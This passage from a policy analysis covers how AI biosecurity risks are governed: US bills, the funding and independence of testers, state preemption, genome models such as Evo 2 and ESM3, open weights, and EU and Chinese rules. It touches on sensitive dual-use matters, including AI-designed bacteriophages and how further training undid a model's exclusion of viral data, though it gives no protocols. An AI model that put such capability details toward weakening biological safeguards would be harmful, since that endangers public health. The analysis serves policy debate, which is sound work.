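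| Hazard-scale framework | NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress lists the incidents that justify an order | No test can trigger an order | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | Not specified |

### Who pays the tester?

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers would hire the organisations that judge them. Banning payment that depends on the result would prevent an obvious abuse, but the organisations would still be under pressure to be lenient, even if no developer threatened them. Suppose six developers each need an IVO and two IVOs share the work equally. Each IVO has three clients, so if it drives one away by being strict, it loses a third of its income.

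The FRONTIER Act has some safeguards against this. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could have an IVO do an extra assessment at any time, including to check earlier findings. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

But the bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would assess AI models if one mistake could bankrupt them. This much protection would leave the threat of losing its licence as an IVO's main reason to be careful, and an Under Secretary with only two IVOs to choose from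 might hesitate to revoke a licence.

A simple improvement would be for the agency to assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. An IVO would then not risk losing a client by being strict. Federal examiners don't have this problem, but they may hope for a better-paid job at the company they oversee, so they would need a waiting period before taking one.

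### Do governments have the testers?

CAISI is the obvious public tester in the United States, since it already evaluates leading models and is part of the department that would enforce the FRONTIER Act. An earlier, much longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

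That would easily cover the $20 million of screening and in-depth studies in the earlier example, but CAISI would also have to find the staff. Eight studies a year on the scale of the novice trial, with four people on each, would need at least 32 skilled people. CAISI also has to test for hacking and other dangers.

Governments already depend on outside specialists such as SecureBio. If the FRONTIER Act passed, IVOs would compete for the same few specialists. UK AISI also tests leading American models and could share the work or check CAISI's results. So governments can probably test the most capable models before release, but they don't yet seem able to run frequent laboratory studies.

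Government testers can use secret intelligence more easily than private ones can. When judging whether a model would help a real attacker, it helps to know which groups are seeking biological weapons and what is holding them back, and much of that information is secret. The hazard-scale framework would bring in the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, whose staff can work with secret information. The FRONTIER Act sets conditions for an IVO's qualifications and independence but doesn't mention security clearances. CAISI could fill this gap by running the most sensitive tests itself and leaving the rest to IVOs.

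### An official who acts too readily, or not at all

The commerce secretary is a political appointee whose department also promotes American business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before restricting a model but could ignore the advice. A Secretary could therefore use a doubtful finding against a company that had annoyed the president. The written reasons and later court review would discourage this, though the Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

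Inaction could be just as harmful and would be harder to detect. The Secretary would have no deadline for responding to an IVO's referral and wouldn't have to explain a decision not to act. State attorneys general could ask to receive the referrals and might notice the inaction, but they couldn't issue the order themselves. Requiring the Secretary to respond within a few days and send Congress a written explanation would make it harder to protect a friendly company.

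The bill's detailed conflict-of-interest rules also apply to IVOs and not to the Secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation hasn't established that they did. But Nvidia supplies chips to AI developers, so the same question could arise over an order against one of its customers.

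The FRONTIER Act would at least make it harder to improvise another remedy like the Fable 5 order. No official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act, and a developer could sue if one tried. An administration might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign users.

### Would federal rules replace state ones?

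The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), but the July bill's override has no end date. Anthropic's draft would also override similar state rules.

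Jay Obernolte's office argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. This is a good argument in the case of biological testing, since a developer gains nothing from running four slightly different virology tests, and few states could hire the people to check them. It is a weaker reason to remove every state's power to act when the federal government doesn't. A federal law with a slow or lenient IVO system could end the outside audits in Illinois and put little in their place.

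In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to overriding the state laws and criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblowing is especially relevant to biological tests. Much of their content has to stay secret, so often only an employee would know that a company had chosen an easy test or left out a bad result. Anthropic's draft does include whistleblower protections.

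Trahan has been rewriting the bill to meet some of these objections. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

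Her approach would let a state keep a tougher rule, such as compulsory biological tests before release. But it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. Illinois requires an annual audit, while the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO's report every six months, but only from the largest developers. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by listing which state duties would still apply.

### What the new Congress changes

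The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But like the DNA screening bills, the act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lau and colleagues put their margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democratic committee chairs will be able to set the agenda and summon company executives to testify. Cantwell could lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, which would give her framework a better chance. Democratic control probably also makes it less likely that a federal law will simply remove the states' rules.

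The Democrats don't yet agree on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they would lose influence. Hendrix reports that before the election, the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the Great American AI Act could not be the basis for productive dialogue. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, may be a better place to find a compromise.

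Trump is still president after the election, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats agreed, they would need four Republicans. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted. Any law also has to be acceptable to Democrats who may not want to give Trump's commerce secretary more power, and that could increase support for involving a judge.

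New IVOs would take time to set up. If the president signed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If it got its licence in January 2028, the duty would begin in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power has no such delay, so for about eighteen months the Secretary could suspend a model for biological risk before the law required a licensed IVO to test it.

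## Can the rules reach specialised biological models, open weights and foreign developers?

The bills in Congress mainly target a few rich American companies. A university laboratory could publish a leading model of DNA while staying far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Rules like these also do little about a model that anyone can download, or one whose developer is in another country.

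### What genome models can do

Evo 2, the successor to Evo, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. From these figures, the usual rule of thumb gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for training. That is roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

In August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used much smaller versions of Evo and Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters each, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a well-studied phage with 11 genes that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working phages.

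Some of the 16 differed markedly from any known natural phage. One had a genome only about 93 per cent similar to known natural genomes, and some guidelines treat anything below 95 per cent as a new species. Another contained a protein from a distant relative, although earlier researchers had found that putting this protein into the original phage killed it. A mixture of the new phages overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the original, which a mixture of natural phages failed to do. Doctors could eventually use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

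The phages are no danger to people, as The New York Times (2026) explains, because they all resemble a virus that can infect only bacteria. Designing them also took a great deal of expertise. King and colleagues had to write their own software to find the genes in the designs, because none of six standard tools could find all 11 in the natural phage. About 19 in 20 designs failed. *From prompts to genomes* explains more generally that a model can write a plausible genome that doesn't work, since a virus also has to copy itself, package its DNA and suit its host. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

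The experiment is still a reason to test these models. According to Common Dreams, Johns Hopkins researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote in *Science* that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but have no adequate governance for it.

### What the developers left out

Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. King and colleagues say this prevents the model, as published, from designing such viruses. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, removed viral proteins from the open version's training data, and that version scored noticeably lower on virus-related tests.

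But further training undid part of the precaution, as it had with the first Evo. Other scientists later trained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting human viral sequences and gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

A regulator should therefore test an open biological model twice, once as the developer intends to publish it and once after a modest amount of further training. Evaluators could run the second test without using a dangerous virus, by leaving a benign family of viruses out of the original training and measuring how quickly the model learns it.

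### The lower threshold that disappeared

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequences. The reports had to cover the results of safety tests and how the company protected the weights. Evo 2's largest version would have been well over the biological threshold.

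Under the order, officials would have learned which models existed, but they couldn't have blocked a model's release. The order also addressed companies, so a university might have argued that it was exempt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes as part of a largely hands-off approach to regulation. None of the FRONTIER Act's three tiers has a lower threshold for biological models.

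A fixed computation threshold would have needed regular revision anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubles about every six months. If biological models grew at that rate, a typical model would use ten times as much computation within 20 months, and a threshold meant for exceptional models would soon cover ordinary ones.

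### Why the EU's guidance appears to leave biology out

Under the EU AI Act, only a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. It must have taken more than 10²³ operations to train, and it must generate language or turn text into images or video. A protein or genome model may meet the training threshold but seems to fail the output requirement.

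The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It gives models of weather patterns and physical systems as examples of what falls outside the rules, and Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 closely resembles these. Yet the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The legislators evidently had biological models in mind, but the guidelines seem to exclude them before their systemic risk is considered.

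Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways to bring them back. The Commission could confirm that "language" includes the sequences of letters that represent proteins and DNA, or it could use an exception in the guidelines for models that don't meet the rough test but still show significant generality and do a wide range of distinct tasks well. The second is more convincing, because the Commission's reasons for choosing language plainly refer to human language, whereas the exception exists for models that the rough test misclassifies. The law firm Freshfields also stresses that the test is only indicative.

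Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model now and revise the guidelines. Amending the Act so that a model could be classed as systemic-risk without being general-purpose would be more robust but much slower. They also suggest rules outside the Act, such as adding biological models to the EU's export-control list.

Even if the Commission adopted the broader reading, the Act would still exempt models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins points out that commercial models such as the largest ESM3 don't qualify for this exemption, but according to CAS, an American chemical information service, most genome-scale design so far has come from non-profit and academic groups. Some of the models that most need testing might therefore be exempt.

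The other problem is that the only ESM3 model with public weights is probably too small to reach even the 10²³ threshold. Hopkins gives about 10²⁴ training operations for the largest ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues give nearly the same figure for the public model, which is the smallest at 1.4 billion parameters, and that can hardly be right. By the rule of thumb, one pass through ESM3's 771 billion tokens would take the small model about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach that figure.

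### Computing power, data or capability?

Legislators could look at a model's training data instead of the amount of computation used to train it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. The vast majority falls into Level 0, which has no restrictions. The higher levels run from general data on viruses that infect eukaryotes to data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. Scientists could work with the most sensitive new data inside secure computing systems, without taking copies. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly matters most.

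The proposal governs access to data, but its levels could also determine which models need a test. A developer knows what is in its training set before it spends money on training, and an inspector can check the records. The weakness is that a model might learn something dangerous from ordinary data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on what viral sequences do is especially important, but acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that became common, they would have to revise the levels.

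Measured capability is what the law really cares about, but nobody knows a model's capability until somebody has tested it.

| Basis for scope | Works best for | What it misses | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The largest general-purpose models | Small biological models, and cheap further training | Before training |
| Training data | Models that learned from sensitive pathogen data, whatever their size | Abilities learned from ordinary data | Before training |
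| Measured capability | Models that have already had a good test | Models nobody has tested, and abilities the testers failed to bring out | After testing |

The three work better in sequence. Requiring a $100,000 screen for each of the 1,107 biological tools in the count cited earlier would cost about $111 million, mostly to test harmless software. If one tool in 20 had used data from the sensitive levels, screening only those would cost about $5.5 million. The regulator could also screen any biological model above a computing threshold, in case it had learned something unexpected, and keep full evaluations for models that scored high on the screen. It would also need the power to order tests of a model that met neither condition, because some developers will be wrong about their own data.

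### Who pays when the developer is a university?

A group of four researchers can't do the safety testing that OpenAI does before a launch, and may need to publish before a rival group does. If the law gave such a group the same duties as a large company, the group might drop the project or release less of its work.

The government could do the testing instead. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced biological tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and from AI safety institutes abroad. CSIS notes that only a handful of these tools have any safeguards. Free testing would appeal to a laboratory that wants to act responsibly but doesn't know how.

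In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could do similar work. According to the Hindustan Times, it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it aims to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Testing academic models would suit the second aim. But if the companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the money, so the lab will need to show that they have no say over tests of their own models.

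Even free testing takes time, so a fair scheme would give the laboratory an answer within a fixed period, perhaps three weeks. The laboratory could publish its paper while it waits, but not the model's weights. Research funders could make the test a condition of their grants, as the US government now does with DNA screening. That would reach many university groups without a new law, though it would miss privately funded ones.

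### What is left after the weights are public

Most remedies stop working once the weights are public, because they depend on the developer controlling the model. Protection then has to come almost entirely from excluding data from training, which still helps as long as nobody supplies the missing data, and from DNA suppliers checking orders.

A regulator can let a hosted chatbot launch with a temporary filter and finish testing later, but it has to finish testing open weights before release because they can't be recalled. The EU's Code of Practice gets this wrong for open models, since it allows the full results to arrive after launch. The weights should also stay private until any appeal is decided. A developer that wins can publish them the next day, but a ruling for the regulator would come too late if they were already public.

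Developers can also release a model in stages. ESM3's owner published the smallest version and kept the two larger ones on its own servers, behind safety filters. A law could require a period of hosted access before a developer publishes the weights of any model that did well on the screen. Suppose such a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability the testers missed, and 90 days of hosted use would reveal 60 per cent of those cases. Publishing the weights immediately would carry a 5 per cent risk of irreversibly releasing a dangerous ability. Waiting 90 days would cut that risk to 2 per cent, but would delay everyone who wanted the weights.

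### The case for openness

Open models let scientists check each other's results, adapt a tool to a new problem and work on confidential data without sending it to a company. A laboratory in a poor country can use an open model without paying for access or passing an American company's vetting. King and colleagues were able to adapt Evo to design phages because they could retrain it, which they couldn't have done through a chat interface.

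Open weights also make some safety research possible. Outsiders learned how easily further training undoes Evo's data exclusion because they had the model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive data would make publishing models safer, because attackers would have a harder time getting the data they need to retrain them.

Supporters of open weights also argue that withholding one model achieves little if a similar one is already available. As with the chatbot developer's appeal in the four-level example, this argument should count only if somebody has tested both models for the same dangerous ability, because equal scores in mathematics wouldn't show that the models are equally dangerous.

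Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight general-purpose models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate is a year old and concerns general ability, so the gap in biology may be different. If it is similar, a filter on a leading chatbot would delay access to dangerous abilities by a few months, until someone could download a similarly capable model with no filter. Governments would have that long to get DNA suppliers and hospitals ready.

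There may be even less time with biological models, because some of the best ones are open from the start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The assessment found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how freely its developers shared it.

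### What Chinese rules require

Many of the strongest open-weight language models come from China, where the binding rules on generative AI are mostly about content. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out what the assessment should cover, mainly political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. Under the standard, developers should also pay attention to the risk that someone will use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for this.

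The standard does show that China is willing to set numerical limits. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a bank of acceptable ones. Officials could add biology questions to both banks fairly easily. But the 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they may not apply to a company that only publishes weights or only serves customers abroad.

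Voluntary documents go further. China's national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers that covers biological threats, among other areas. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Like the safety policies of American companies, which it resembles, it relies on developers to follow it.

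Most of the evidence on Chinese models' safeguards is unfavourable. CSIS reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive said a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information critical to making biological weapons. He was describing a competitor's model, but a DeepSeek model also came last in SecureBio's refusal tests a year later.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

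After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The incident channel could help if, for example, a thief stole the weights of a model with a dangerous biological ability, because the other government could warn its DNA suppliers. However, the channel does not require anyone to test a model beforehand.

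China and the United States might find it easier to agree on tests than on limits. Neither government would have to reveal its best models to compare methods, and both have reason to fear an epidemic that starts in the other country. The Chinese and American institutes behind the INHR recommendations have already agreed that such tests should exist. As a modest first step, both governments could run the same harmless test on an open model that each can download, then compare results. Sharing the questions from more sensitive tests would be harder, since each side might suspect the other of using them to improve its weapons research.

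### What a state can do at its border

A government can regulate foreign companies that want customers in its country. Under the EU AI Act, a provider anywhere in the world has to comply if its model is accessible in the EU, as Chambers' *Navigating the EU’s AI Act* explains. A government can block a hosted service that ignores its rules, keep it out of app stores and public contracts, and fine any local subsidiary.

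None of this stops someone from downloading a model. Once copies are circulating, border controls will mostly inconvenience honest users. The state has more influence over the companies that distribute and run models. The open version of ESM3, for example, is on Hugging Face and GitHub, two American platforms that also distribute many foreign models. A US law could require such platforms to withhold the weights of any biological model that met the data or computing condition until it had passed the screen. It could also require cloud companies that run open models for customers to add the safeguards required of domestic developers, wherever the model came from.

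A determined person could still get the file from a foreign site and run it on their own computer. But the extra steps would stop some people, and the platforms' records might help investigators find others.

### Does it help to go first?

If attackers can switch to a foreign model, a national mandate protects people only to the extent that the foreign model is less useful for an attack. Suppose that someone attempting a biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, 3 in 10,000 with the best foreign open model and 5 in 10,000 with a domestic model that has no safeguards. If the mandate makes the domestic model useless to attackers and they all switch, the chance falls from 5 to 3 in 10,000. That is a 40 per cent reduction, but only half of what the mandate would achieve if other countries did the same, which would bring the chance down to 1 in 10,000. The benefit disappears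 once the foreign model is as useful to attackers as the domestic one was without safeguards.

A mandate therefore helps most while the leading models are closed and belong to companies it covers, as is roughly the case for general-purpose models in the United States. A small country with no leading developer would gain much less by acting alone, and would do better to recognise another country's tests and spend its money on DNA screening.

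A mandate would reach a smaller share of biological models, because developers all over the world make them and many are already public. But it could still spread to other countries. Hopkins expects the EU's approach to influence other jurisdictions, as its privacy law did, and a developer that has already paid for one country's test has little reason to oppose the same test elsewhere. The international network of government testers could help by agreeing to accept any test done properly in a member country. China is not a member, so its developers would still have to pass a test abroad or do without the certificate.
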